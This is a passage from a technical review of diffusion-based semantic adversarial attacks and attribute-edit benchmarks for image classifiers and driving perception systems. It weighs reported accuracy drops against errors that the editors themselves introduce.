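Face editors work because faces share a common structure and come with labels. For photographs of anything else, attackers have turned to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. These models compress a picture into a code. Training mixes the code with random noise and teaches a network to predict the noise. If the code has weight 0.8 and the noise has weight 0.6, a code value of 0.5 with noise of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network predicts noise of −0.9, the estimate of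 the original value is (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.425. Generation starts from pure noise and repeats this correction many times, while a text prompt steers each prediction.

To edit an existing photograph, the model must keep most of it. One method trains the network to take the photograph as an additional input alongside an instruction such as "make it snow". Another adds some noise to the photograph, but too little to erase its broad layout, and then removes the noise. A third, inversion, computes a partly noisy state from which the model would regenerate the original photograph, then denoises from that state with a changed prompt. Because the state already contains the scene, the picture changes mainly where the new words apply. A mask can limit the change further by restoring everything outside a chosen region at each denoising step.

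An adversarial search can enter at several points in this process. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Attack*, let it control how strongly the photograph and the instruction steer each step. The ordinary editor computes three noise predictions, one with no guidance (e₀), one that uses the photograph (e₁) and one that uses the photograph and the instruction (e₂). It combines them as

e₀ + 1.5 · (e₁ − e₀) + 7.5 · (e₂ − e₁).

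Liu, Wei and colleagues multiply the second term by an array A and the third by an array B, both with values between 0 and 1. If the three predictions for one number in the code are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.34, the ordinary result is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.70. With A at 1 and B at 0.2, it becomes 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.46, so the instruction has less influence on that part of the picture. Projected gradient descent adjusts A and B for up to 200 steps, with a penalty if the edited picture differs too much from the photograph on LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the features a neural network extracts from them.

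Instruct2Attack tested 5,000 ImageNet photographs with five instructions each. Four were the same for every photograph (night, snow, a sketch and a vintage photo), and GPT-4 wrote the fifth from a caption of the picture. For the six undefended classifiers, average accuracy fell from 70–85% to 1–9%. A Swin-L model trained to resist pixel attacks kept 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pixel attacks, but only 4.98% under Instruct2Attack.

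These figures include the effect of the edits themselves. Turning a photograph into a sketch probably lowers accuracy somewhat before any search begins. Some instructions may also change the correct label. GPT-4 proposed adding a teddy bear to a photograph of a baby's crib, for example, and "teddy bear" is also an ImageNet label.

### Attacks that only see the label

Instruct2Attack needs the classifier's weights. Wang and Cullina, in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, describe a 2026 attack called AdvDiffEdit that needs only to know whether the label has changed. It works by accepting and rejecting random noise:

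1. Add noise to the code of the photograph, starting at a strength of 0.3, where 0 means no noise and 1 means the full schedule.
2. Try up to 50 different noise patterns. For each one, make the one-step estimate of the clean picture and ask the classifier for its label. Accept the first pattern that changes the label, or raise the strength if none does.
3. Nudge the accepted pattern in random directions. Keep a nudge only if the label stays wrong and the picture moves closer to the original.
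4. Remove the noise in full and query the classifier again, because the error sometimes disappears at this stage. If it does, repeat the process at a lower strength.

The one-step estimate saves computation because removing all the noise takes many runs of the network. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 96.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with about 1,000 queries and 24 seconds per picture. Boundary Attack, an older method that changes pixels directly, reached 93.0% with 20,000 queries.

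The success rate depends on how much noise the attack may add. Without the nudging step, it was 5.6% with noise strength capped at 0.3, 35.5% at 0.4, 75.4% at 0.5 and 97.3% at 0.6. Most successes therefore need an edit strong enough to change the picture's content. Wang and Cullina assess the results with LPIPS, other automatic scores and examples, but none of these establishes that a person would still give each picture its original label.

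They present transfer between classifiers as a sign that the edits are meaningful. On average, 59.5% of the pictures made against ResNet-50 also fooled three other networks, compared with 8.2% for Boundary Attack. The high transfer rate shows that the changes are not peculiar to one network, but alone it can't establish that the pictures still show the original object, because an edit that really turned one object into another would also change every classifier's prediction.

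The same ambiguity affects an attack from September 2026. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext to add a second, less prominent object, called a carrier, to the background. In the version described here, the attack then inverts the edited picture to a partly noisy state and adds the classifier's gradient to each step as the model regenerates the picture, with the aim of producing one particular wrong label.

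The method scales each gradient to a fixed overall size, so a larger gradient on the carrier leaves a smaller update for the main subject. If the gradient has size 3 on the subject and 4 on the rest of the picture, the subject receives 3/√(9 + 16) = 0.6 of the update. Adding a carrier with a gradient of size 12 reduces that to 3/√(9 + 16 + 144) = 0.23. Under strong attacks that always succeeded, the subject stayed closer to its original appearance with a carrier (feature similarity 0.98) than without one (0.79).

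Jiang and colleagues tested 20 subjects, such as a particular dog or teapot, with 30 target labels each.

| Object added to the background | ResNet-50 gives the target label | Target in the top five of other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 2.2% |
| Resembles the target but is something else | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Belongs to the target class | 99.7% | 52.1% |

Transfer is high only in the last row, where the picture contains an object of the target class. A classifier that lists "ambulance" among its top five labels for a dog with an ambulance behind it has not made much of a mistake. In a blinded test, people picked the original subject as the main content in 5,398 of 5,400 pictures. This confirms that the original label is still right, but the target label can be right too.

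### Pictures generated from scratch

All the attacks described so far start from a picture. Some diffusion attacks start from only a text prompt, so there is no original photograph with a known label and no set S(x) of permitted changes around it. These attacks can be used to measure how often generated pictures fool a classifier, but not its worst-case accuracy on a given set of photographs. The experimenter also has to check that each generated picture shows what the prompt asked for. Jiang and colleagues' attack falls in between, because it edits pictures that a diffusion model has already generated.

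*SD-NAE* (2023) keeps the starting noise fixed and changes the numbers that represent one word of the prompt. If the prompt asks for a cat, the search adjusts the representation of "cat" over 20 gradient steps so that the model draws something that a person sees as a cat and a ResNet-50 classifies as something else. Each of the 200 attempts began with a picture that the classifier got right, and 43.5% produced one that it got wrong but people still recognised as the intended class. The success rate was only 20% when the search changed the representation of the whole sentence, and 10% when it changed the starting noise. Changing the noise may work less well because the gradient weakens as it passes back through all the denoising steps. Spreading the change over the whole sentence wastes much of it on words and padding that don't affect the object. The set was small, and the ten classes, such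 as broccoli and lion, were chosen to be unambiguous.

Hu and colleagues instead make up for the missing original by having their generator produce a harmless version alongside each adversarial picture. An attack counts only if the classifier gets the harmless version right. They used the gradient of a ResNet-50 to make six pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested them on six classifiers. On average, 62.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 47.4% for SD-NAE under the same rules.

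Hu and colleagues also question what should count as success, since a classifier that answers "tiger shark" when the prompt asked for a great white shark reveals little about robustness. When they counted only answers outside a broader category, the success rate dropped to 47.9%. In a smaller experiment with four possible answers (police car, ambulance, taxi and school bus), pictures made to fool an older image-and-text model also fooled LLaVA-1.5 in 22% and Qwen2.5-VL in 35% of the cases where the model had recognised the harmless version. They tested only the 7-billion-parameter versions of these vision-language models, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

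### Attribute edits and disguised pixel changes

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, distinguishes attacks that change pixel values from attacks that change a network's internal representation of the picture. Joshi and colleagues' glasses slider and Instruct2Attack are both of the second kind, but the slider is one number with a meaning, while Instruct2Attack's arrays A and B contain 8,192 numbers. The instruction makes the scene snowy, and the search sets how the snow appears in every part of the picture. With that many numbers to adjust, the search could also add a fine pattern, hidden in the snow, that works like pixel noise.

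Cleaning an attacked picture and classifying it again helps separate the effect of the visible edit from that of faint patterns. The defence DiffPure cleans a picture by adding a little noise and removing it with a diffusion model, which tends to erase faint patterns but leaves the scene intact. Instruct2Attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended Swin-L to 8.40%. When DiffPure cleaned the pictures first, accuracy was 55.18%, compared with 81.40% for cleaned photographs that had not been attacked. A snowy scene is still snowy after cleaning, so much of the damage must have come from fine detail rather than the snow. The remaining gap of 26 points is a better estimate of the visible edit's effect, though cleaning may also leave some of the fine pattern behind. Attacks that take DiffPure into account can get around it. On 200 photographs with the snow instruction, one such attack reduced the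 accuracy of a ResNet-18 behind DiffPure from 43.5% to 7.0%.

The transfer rates in Jiang and colleagues' experiment support the same conclusion. Without a carrier, their attack made ResNet-50 predict the target label 93.3% of the time, but other classifiers ranked that label in their top five only 2.2% of the time. If the edits had made the target label more reasonable, other networks should have ranked it highly more often. Wang and Cullina report a related pattern at edit strengths below about 0.3, where their random search almost never succeeded but gradient-based attacks often did, by adding faint high-frequency noise.

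Hu and colleagues describe another problem with attacks that send the gradient back through the whole diffusion process. The diffusion model is also a neural network, so the search can find inputs that make it generate the wrong object. If the prompt asked for a cat and the classifier labels the image "dog", the image may show a dog, in which case the classifier is correct and the search has fooled the diffusion model instead.

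## Tests on edited photographs, and the errors the editor adds

An experimenter can also use a learned editor without any search, by making one kind of change to every photograph, such as a busier background, and comparing the classifier's accuracy before and after. The difference measures the average effect of changing a single attribute, which is easier to interpret than an attack's success rate. However, the editor's own mistakes can also lower accuracy, so the reliability of the measurement depends on the quality of the editor.

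### Background, size, position and direction

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, edited 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals, from 373 classes, in 11 ways each, which gave 47,872 pictures. Each photograph came with a mask M, which is 1 on the animal and 0 everywhere else. To change the background, the method adds noise to the photograph and removes it with a diffusion model over 50 steps. At every step it puts the animal back:

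picture = M · (original with the same amount of noise) + (1 − M) · (output of the diffusion model).

Background edits change only the animal's surroundings. To make them busier, each step also follows the gradient of a complexity score, the sum of the amplitudes in the picture's frequency spectrum, which is low for a clear sky and high for a thicket of branches. Reversing the gradient gives a plainer background. For the other attributes, a separate model paints over the animal. The method then pastes the animal back at a different size, place or angle and blends the edges in 25 diffusion steps.

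The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost. The seven classifiers in the second column, which include ResNet-50, started with accuracies of 92% to 96%.

| Edit | Mean of seven classifiers | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise added and removed) | 1.34 | 1.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Plainer background | 6.19 | 7.30 | 5.32 | 3.75 |
| Busier background | 9.23 | 13.35 | 8.43 | 4.86 |
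| Background from another photograph | 11.86 | 13.34 | 10.98 | 6.04 |
| Animal fills 10% of the picture | 5.77 | 7.25 | 4.00 | 2.25 |
| Animal fills 5% of the picture | 18.34 | 21.26 | 14.51 | 9.47 |
| Animal fills 5%, random position | 22.60 | 26.46 | 18.82 | 12.40 |
| Animal rotated at random | 18.79 | 25.12 | 14.95 | 13.01 |

The 9.23-point loss for a busier background, which Li, Chen and colleagues give in their summary, covers the smaller model in each of seven families. The larger models in those families lost 7.80 points on average. On a bigger set of 10,919 photographs, which included objects other than animals, the average losses were 12.22 points for background edits and 22.21 points for size edits.

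Li, Chen and colleagues expected plainer backgrounds to make objects easier to recognise, but accuracy fell by 6.19 points. The classifiers may rely on the surroundings, so that a bird is harder to recognise without its branches. The gradient that steers the background may also leave traces that lower accuracy, whichever way it changes the background.

Changing an animal's position lowers accuracy by much less than the drop listed in the table. A large animal has little room to move, so Li, Chen and colleagues moved only animals they had already shrunk to 5% of the picture. Shrinking alone lowered accuracy by 18.34 points, which leaves about 4 for the move. The animals in the rotation test had not been shrunk to this size, so the 18.79-point drop there is a better guide to the effect of a single attribute.

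### Edits described in words

The masks and formulas of ImageNet-E limit it to a few attributes. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, in *LANCE*, used language to choose the changes instead:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one concept in the caption. They had trained it on about 600 example edits written by GPT-3.5. The concept can be the subject, an object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture, for example a painting instead of a photograph.
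3. A diffusion model inverts the photograph to a noisy state and regenerates it with the changed caption.

They applied this to 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context, and kept 781 edited pictures. As a control, they regenerated the photographs with their original captions. For comparison, they made a second set in which a simpler program replaced one random word of each caption.

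| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
| Regenerated without an edit | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
| One random word changed | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
| One chosen concept changed | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

The chosen edits reduced the classifiers' performance by 4 to 8 points. Changes to the background shifted confidence in the correct label the most, followed by changes to the type of picture. Grouping similar edits showed which details mattered for a given class. For photographs labelled "seat belt", changing "car" to "bus" in the caption shifted ResNet-50's confidence in the label by 31 points on average, although the picture barely changed.

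Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, edited 1,000 ImageNet photographs using the same inversion method and prompts they wrote by hand. They tested 24 classifiers, three of which appear in the table.

| Edit | Example | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.3% | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| Context | on the moon | 60.7% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
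| Weather | in the fog | 58.1% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Colour | a new colour | 55.0% | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Texture | made of metal | 50.3% | 56.6% | 63.1% |
| Drawing | a pencil drawing | 40.0% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

All 24 classifiers did worst on drawings. The ranking of the other edits is less certain because some prompts suit only certain objects. The texture prompts apply only to furniture, tools and buildings, so the texture scores apparently come from a different mix of classes than the scores for unedited photographs. Mofayezi and Medghalchi conclude that convolutional networks withstand these edits better than transformers. ConvNeXt-B beat the transformer Swin-B on every kind of edit, but in ImageNet-E the transformers lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 did, so architecture alone is a poor predictor of robustness to edits.

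The losses here, from 10 to 33 points for these three models, are much larger than the 4 to 8 points in LANCE. Turning a photograph into a pencil drawing changes it more than adding a new adjective does, which probably explains part of the difference. Bad edits may explain another part, since Prabhu and colleagues discarded pictures that failed automatic checks, while Mofayezi and Medghalchi report no such filter.

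### A test set made of shared failures

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, report far larger drops, but they generated their pictures from scratch with Stable Diffusion. Their prompts, such as "a backpack in the wheat field", paired 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. They kept only the pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. After people checked the labels, 4,835 pictures remained.

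On this set, ResNet-101 scored 12.64%, compared with 67.66% on ImageNet photographs, and ViT-L/16 scored 9.27%, compared with 68.67%. A CLIP model not used in the selection scored 21.90%, compared with 67.95%. ResNet-101 scored 12% to 14% on each of the three attributes. ViT-L/16 did worse on new backgrounds (7.68%) than on new textures (14.06%) or materials (15.53%).

These figures don't measure how often a new background causes an error, because the selection removed the pictures that caused none. Before the selection, the largest CLIP model correctly classified 95.79% of the pictures with new backgrounds, 94.02% of those with new textures and 93.75% of those with new materials, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet photographs. The generated pictures were probably easier because each tends to show one object clearly. ImageNet-D therefore resembles an attack that generates many pictures and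 keeps the ones that cause errors. Models that had no part in the selection failed on the same pictures, so the failures are not specific to the models used to select them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two vision-language models from 2023. MiniGPT-4 lost 16.81 points and LLaVA lost 29.67. Both models chose between the correct name and the wrong name that CLIP scored highest. Guessing would give 50%, so their scores are not comparable with those of classifiers that choose from the full list.

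### Newer editors, and tests on driving systems

The most recent tests use much better editors, but they mostly examine systems that use vision for a practical task. In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (August 2026) tested a network that steers a simulated car, an object detector on an experimental NASA rover and a model that marks large rocks in photographs of Mars. Each test starts from a rule, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the car does not accelerate", and changes something the rule does not mention. For every attribute, the editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, made ten versions of each of 100 starting pictures.

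The method works in rounds, the first of which changes a broad attribute, such as the vehicle ahead. A vision-language model then compares the pictures that caused failures with the originals and lists what changed. The next round edits only the features listed most often. For the rule about the vehicle ahead, the edits narrowed from "vehicle" to "colour" and then to particular colours, including teal, which was not on the original list.

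The driving network broke the rule in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead was made green, 11.3% when it was made blue, and 10.5% when it was turned into a truck. Of the weather edits to the Mars images, only a dust storm caused any failures, in 2.4% of tests. Across all the tests Mozumder and colleagues report, 16.3% exposed a failure. This average overestimates the failure rate for an arbitrary edit, because they left out several combinations of rule and attribute after the first round found no failures in them.

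They also conclude that changing several features together makes failures more common. For a rule about not steering left, changing the lighting and a traffic-light pole together gave a failure rate of 51.3%, compared with 29.1% and 26.7% when each was changed alone. But a green truck gave a rate of only 25.5%, lower than a green vehicle of any type, so combining features does not always raise the failure rate.

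*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 13 models that label every pixel. Newer models, which learned from far more data and can label objects from open-ended descriptions, were no better than older ones when objects changed size or position. The networks that Mozumder and colleagues tested are older designs. Together the two studies show that object-level edits still cause errors in systems people use, but not how the strongest general models of 2026 would perform.

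### Four ways an editor can distort the result

A drop in accuracy on edited photographs shows that the classifier is vulnerable to the intended attribute change only if two conditions both hold: the editor made that change and little else, and the original label is still correct. Editors can make four kinds of error, one of which hides classifier failures while the other three tend to create them.

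**Missing variation.** If the editor cannot draw the pictures that would fool the classifier, the classifier looks safer than it is. Gokhale and colleagues trained a classifier to name the colour of a single rendered object whose size, shape, material and position could vary. In one experiment, the training pictures showed small objects only in the northwest, medium ones only in the northeast and large ones only in the southeast. The test pictures used other combinations, such as a small object in the southeast. As a stand-in for the unknown process that produces such pictures, they used AttGAN, the face editor, but trained it on the same limited set, so it had to extrapolate to the missing combinations. ImageNet-E has a simpler gap, because it rotates a flat cut-out of the animal and cannot show the animal from behind.

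Editing one attribute can change others. Prabhu and colleagues found that editing "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender, and that editing "people" to "athletes" changed their apparent race. An experimenter who saw accuracy fall after such an edit would blame the occupation, though the cause might be the body or the face. Yin and colleagues describe a more local problem, edits leakage, in which an editor told to recolour an object also alters details around it or leaves artefacts along its edges. This is especially harmful when a model must label every pixel, because the errors may appear in parts of the picture that were never meant to change.

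**Changes to the label.** Some of the pictures that AttGAN produced for Gokhale and colleagues contained two objects of different colours, so the question "what colour is the object?" had no single right answer. In LANCE, the editor turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar", which made the label wrong because a stapler has no space bar. Colour edits can also make the label wrong for ImageNet classes partly defined by colour, such as "red fox" and "grey fox".

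An edit can also make a second label correct without making the original one wrong. One LANCE photograph showed huskies pulling a sled, and ResNet-50 gave the correct label, "dogsled", a probability of 53%. After the editor replaced the huskies with schnauzers, the classifier predicted "standard schnauzer" with a probability of 80%. Prabhu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the training set contains few schnauzers pulling sleds. But the edited picture does show schnauzers, and "standard schnauzer" is an ImageNet class, so this is a weak example of an error.

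**Hidden pixel patterns.** An editor can leave faint patterns that work like a pixel attack, as AttGAN did when trained without a discriminator. The risk is greatest when a classifier's gradient steers the editor. One of the background edits in ImageNet-E follows the gradient of a separate classifier's loss instead of the complexity score. It lowered the seven classifiers' accuracy by 27.87 points on average, three times the drop from the ordinary busier background.

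A ResNet-50 trained to withstand pixel attacks gives some idea of whether such patterns caused the drop.

| Edit | Ordinary ResNet-50 loses | ResNet-50 trained against pixel attacks loses |
|---|---|---|
| None (noise added and removed) | 1.97 | 0.66 |
| Busier background | 13.35 | 13.62 |
| Background steered by a classifier | 29.92 | 37.87 |
| Animal fills 5% of the picture | 21.26 | 25.51 |

Most of the accuracy drops under the real edits probably come from changes a person could see. If faint patterns had caused most of the damage, the network trained against pixel attacks should have lost less accuracy than the ordinary one, but it lost as much or more. It did lose less when the diffusion model only added and removed noise, which suggests that this process leaves some faint traces. The comparison is rough, because the network trained against pixel attacks started from 81.96% accuracy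 and the ordinary one from 92.69%.

### Two tests of a learned perturbation set

Wong and Kolter propose a way to measure an editor directly, without a classifier. It requires real pairs of pictures, x before a change and x̃ after it. Their editor g takes x and a list of numbers z, and produces a changed picture. The learned perturbation set contains everything it can produce when z is no longer than a limit ε:

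S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

Their first test, the necessary subset property, asks whether the set contains something close to the real change. The set passes with error δ if some x′ in S(x) satisfies

d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance between pictures, such as the average squared difference between their pixels. Measuring the error means finding the closest member of the set, which is the smallest value of d(g(z, x), x̃) over all allowed z.

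The sufficient likelihood property asks whether the real change is also likely when the editor draws z at random. Here the editor's output g(z, x) is the centre of a probability distribution over pictures, p, and the set passes at level δ if

average over random z of p(x̃ | g(z, x)) ≥ δ.

Wong and Kolter use a Gaussian distribution, under which a picture becomes less likely as its squared distance from the centre grows. They can therefore report the expected approximation error, which is the average squared distance between x̃ and random members of the set. A lower value is better.

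Suppose a picture has one pixel, whose real value after the change is 0.8, and an editor can produce 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The closest of these values matches exactly, so the first error is 0. The squared distances are 0.09, 0.04, 0.01, 0 and 0.01, so the expected error is 0.03. If the editor could also produce 0.1 and 0.2, with all seven values equally likely, the first error would still be 0 but the expected error would rise to about 0.14.

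The necessary subset test cannot detect a perturbation set that is too large. A set containing every possible picture, including pictures with the wrong label, would pass it perfectly. The expected error penalises such excess only on average, so a few absurd pictures barely affect it, and an attacker can still find them. Wong and Kolter's choice of ε increases this risk. They make ε just large enough to include the code of every real change in held-out data, so one unusual pair can enlarge the set for all pictures. They argue that a set that is too large is better than one that misses real changes. This is reasonable for training a robust classifier, but less so for counting errors against one.

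They also prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of editor they use, does well on both tests if its training loss is low enough. The bound on the expected error contains a factor that grows exponentially with how far the editor's training falls short, so the measured errors are more informative than the proof.

### Checking the tests on rotation, translation and skew

Wong and Kolter tried both tests on an editor that had learned rotation, translation and skew, for which the true set is known. They rotated MNIST digits by up to 45 degrees, scaled them by factors between 0.7 and 1.3 and placed them at random on a 42-by-42 canvas. They trained the editor only on the resulting pairs, but its network contained five warping components, so its design strongly favored this kind of change.

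The editor's closest output had an average error of 0.11, and the editor's expected error was 0.54. The number of transformed copies of each digit made little difference. With one copy, the two errors were 0.10 and 0.61, and with five they were 0.10 and 0.53. For CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and blur, the errors were 0.005 and 0.029. For photographs of real scenes under different lighting, they were 0.006 and 0.049.

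A misplaced edge raises the squared pixel error much more than a slightly wrong shade does, so we can't conclude that the editor imitates fog 22 times better than it imitates rotation. Suppose a learned rotation puts a white stroke one pixel too far to one side, so that 80 of the canvas's 1,764 pixels swap between black and white. The error is 80/1,764 = 0.045, although a person would hardly notice the shift. A learned fog that is 7% too bright at every pixel has an error of 0.07² = 0.005.

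The two figures also come from different procedures. Finding the closest member of the set exactly is too hard, so Wong and Kolter compute two estimates of the error, neither of which can be lower than the true error. The first uses the z that an encoder network produces from both pictures. The second starts from that z and runs 50 steps of PGD to try to reduce the error. For the digits, the encoder's error was 0.29 and PGD reduced it to 0.11. For the corruptions, the encoder's error was 0.005 and PGD's was 0.006. The summary table gives the lower estimate in each case, which is PGD's for the digits and the encoder's for the corruptions.

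A fairer comparison divides the error of the closest member of each learned set by the expected error for the same kind of change, because both errors depend on the pictures in the same way. With the PGD figure for both sets, the ratio is 0.11/0.54 = 0.20 for the digits and 0.006/0.029 = 0.21 for the corruptions. By this rough measure, the two sets fit their real changes about equally well.

Neither test shows whether a classifier treats the learned picture and the real one alike. Two pictures can be close in squared pixel distance and still receive different labels, as pixel attacks show. Both tests also need real before-and-after pairs. A camera can produce these for lighting, by photographing the same room under 25 different lights, but not for an edit that turns a team of sled huskies into schnauzers.

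### The checks in use, and how many pictures pass

Since such pairs are rare, most experimenters rely on indirect checks. The table lists what four of the tests report.

| Test | Accuracy lost when the editor changes nothing | Edited pictures that keep their label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-E | 0.7 to 2.1 points, 4.9 for CLIP | the mask preserves the animal's own pixels |
| LANCE | 0 to 0.4 points | 95%, judged by people |
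| ImageNet-D | does not apply, as no photograph is edited | 91.09% agreement among people |
| SeFaR | none reported | 93.4%, judged by other models |

Regenerating a photograph without an edit measures what the editor loses in encoding and decoding the picture. In LANCE this loss was almost nothing, so it cannot explain the accuracy drops of 4 to 8 points. But this control does not test the editing itself, where seams and leaks arise. Changing a random word in the caption is a better test of that, because the picture is then edited by the same diffusion model. Random changes did not lower ConvNeXt's accuracy, which suggests that editing alone does little harm to that model. They lowered CLIP's accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the targeted edits, so for CLIP the choice of concept mattered less than whether the picture was edited at all. However, random changes are also real edits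 and may alter the label.

The driving tests by Mozumder and colleagues contain a useful but unplanned control. Under the rule about the vehicle ahead, replacing the whole background caused no failures in the first round, while recolouring the vehicle green led to a failure rate of 39.7%. Both tests used the same network and editor, so if the editor's general artefacts had caused the failures, the larger edit should have caused some too.

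**Similarity filters.** These automatic checks compare the edit with what the experimenter asked for. LANCE uses one on the text and another on the picture. The text filter discards an edit if the changed words are too close in meaning to the label. Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 edited captions by hand and found that this filter had a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 98.4%. It cannot catch an edit that leaves a stapler and no space bar, because the word "stapler" is not especially close to "space bar".

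The picture filter uses CLIP to turn both pictures and both captions into lists of numbers, then checks whether the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. If the picture's numbers change by (0.3, 0.4) and the caption's by (0, 1), the cosine similarity of the two changes is 0.4/(0.5 × 1) = 0.8. A value near 1 means that the picture changed as described, and a value near 0 means that the change was unrelated. The printed formula subtracts this similarity from 1 and keeps the pictures with high scores, which would select the worst edits and is presumably a slip. An edit can pass this filter and still change something else, as long as most of the change is in the caption's direction.

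Li, Chen and colleagues measured the realism of whole sets of pictures with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of features that a network extracts from two sets. A lower distance means the sets are more alike. ImageNet-E with shuffled backgrounds scored 15.57, while an older test that pasted cut-out objects onto new backgrounds scored 34.99. This is good evidence that the ImageNet-E edits look more like photographs overall, but a set can score well even if some of its pictures have the wrong label.

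Human labelling is the only direct check on whether the original label still fits an edited picture. In LANCE, 15 people judged 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. The rate was 99% for edits to adjectives and 93% for edits to the background or the type of picture. They rated realism 4.2 out of 5 and the success of the edit 3.7.

Prabhu and colleagues regard the remaining 5% as too few to matter, but the drops they report are also small. If 5% of the edited pictures no longer show the labelled object, a classifier that handles every edit perfectly will still lose about 5% of its original accuracy. For ConvNeXt that is 0.05 × 85.42 = 4.3 points, and its measured drop was 4.2. For ResNet-50 it is 4.0 points, and the measured drop was 5.8. Fifty pictures are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so changed labels may explain most of these drops or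 only a small part. The drops of 10 to 33 points for text-guided corruptions would be harder to explain this way, but Mofayezi and Medghalchi do not report how many edited pictures still show the labelled object.

SeFaR used other models to check whether its edited pictures were valid, mostly classifiers that were right about 95% of the time. Pass rates were lowest for background edits under a rule about driving on at a green light, at 84.3% for edits to the whole background, 80.5% for edits to its natural features and 71.4% for edits to the density of the trees alone. Mozumder and colleagues looked at the rejected pictures and concluded that many were valid. Even if all of them were invalid, changing the whole background would still have an effect, because 63.7% of those tests failed and invalid pictures could account for at most 15.7 points of that.

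If several models fail on the same picture, or an attack transfers between models, that is evidence against hidden pixel noise, but it doesn't show that the label is right. Selecting pictures by shared failure, as Zhang and colleagues did, raises the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose a generator draws the wrong object in 2% of 10,000 pictures, and four classifiers all disagree with the intended label on 90% of these 200 pictures but on only 1% of the 9,800 correct ones. The selection then contains 180 wrong pictures and 98 correct ones, so about two thirds of it is mislabelled.

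ImageNet-D needed thorough human checking, first by graduate students and then by 679 online workers in 1,540 labelling tasks. The workers' instructions were lenient: they could accept a picture if they recognised the labelled object, or if the object shown could serve the same function. A bowl-shaped tool labelled "ladle" would pass if it could be used as one, and a classifier that called it a bowl would be marked wrong.

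Yin and colleagues discard low-quality pictures, then run a separate segmentation model on the rest. They use its failures to identify regions damaged by the edit, and exclude those regions. Although this removes artefacts, it may also remove regions that are valid but difficult, so the scores are more likely to understate a model's weakness than to exaggerate it.

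## How attribute attacks compare with pixel attacks, and why they are usually weaker

The edited photographs in the previous tests usually lowered accuracy by tens of points at most, whereas pixel attacks often leave an undefended classifier with almost no accuracy. That comparison mixes different classifiers and pictures, but when Gao and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same classifiers, they still found a gap of about 70 to 80 percentage points. Most of the gap probably exists because an attribute attacker can change only a few numbers, though weak searches and the choice of training pictures also contribute.

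### The same classifiers under both attacks

Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on each of four datasets: MNIST digits, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing), CelebA portraits labelled by gender, and microscope pictures of prostate tissue labelled as cancerous or not. For the attribute attack, they used the method of Joshi and colleagues and let it change one attribute in each case. The pixel attack was PGD with ε = 0.1 on digits and clothes and ε = 0.01 on portraits and tissue, about a third of the usual limits.

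| Pictures | Attribute | Unaltered | Attribute search | PGD on pixels | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | size, 0.7 to 1.3 times | 96.84% | 82.36% | 9.83% | 1.18% |
| FashionMNIST | rotation up to 45° | 93.37% | 74.96% | 6.17% | 0.93% |
| CelebA | smile | 95.65% | 88.30% | 10.35% | 7.75% |
| Prostate tissue | rotation up to 45° | 89.71% | 80.70% | 1.42% | 2.17% |

The attribute search lowered accuracy by 7 to 18 points, and the pixel attack lowered it by 85 to 88. This result depends little on the version of each attack. On FashionMNIST, accuracy was 74.51% under the paper's own attribute search and 7.37% under a neural network trained to produce pixel noise.

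### Rotation and noise at once

The last column of the table comes from a joint attack, which changes the attribute and the pixels of the same picture. It repeats three steps ten times:

1. An editor changes the attribute to its current value α. It is a spatial transformer for rotation and size, and a learned face editor for the smile.
2. The noise network adds noise to the edited picture in several small steps, without exceeding ε. A list of random numbers, z, determines which of many possible noise patterns it produces.
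3. The classifier's loss on the result gives a slope for α and for z, and the attack changes both to raise the loss.

The attack adjusts the angle α with the noise already present, so it searches for the angle at which the noise works best, which may not be the angle that does the most harm alone. On FashionMNIST, the noise network alone left accuracy at 7.37%. Adding even a random rotation lowered it to 2.84%, and searching for the angle lowered it to 0.93%.

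On the tissue images, the classifier kept slightly more accuracy under the joint attack than under PGD alone. The joint attack can leave the angle at zero and add only noise, so a thorough joint search would do at least as well as a pixel attack with the same ε. The joint search must therefore have missed some errors.

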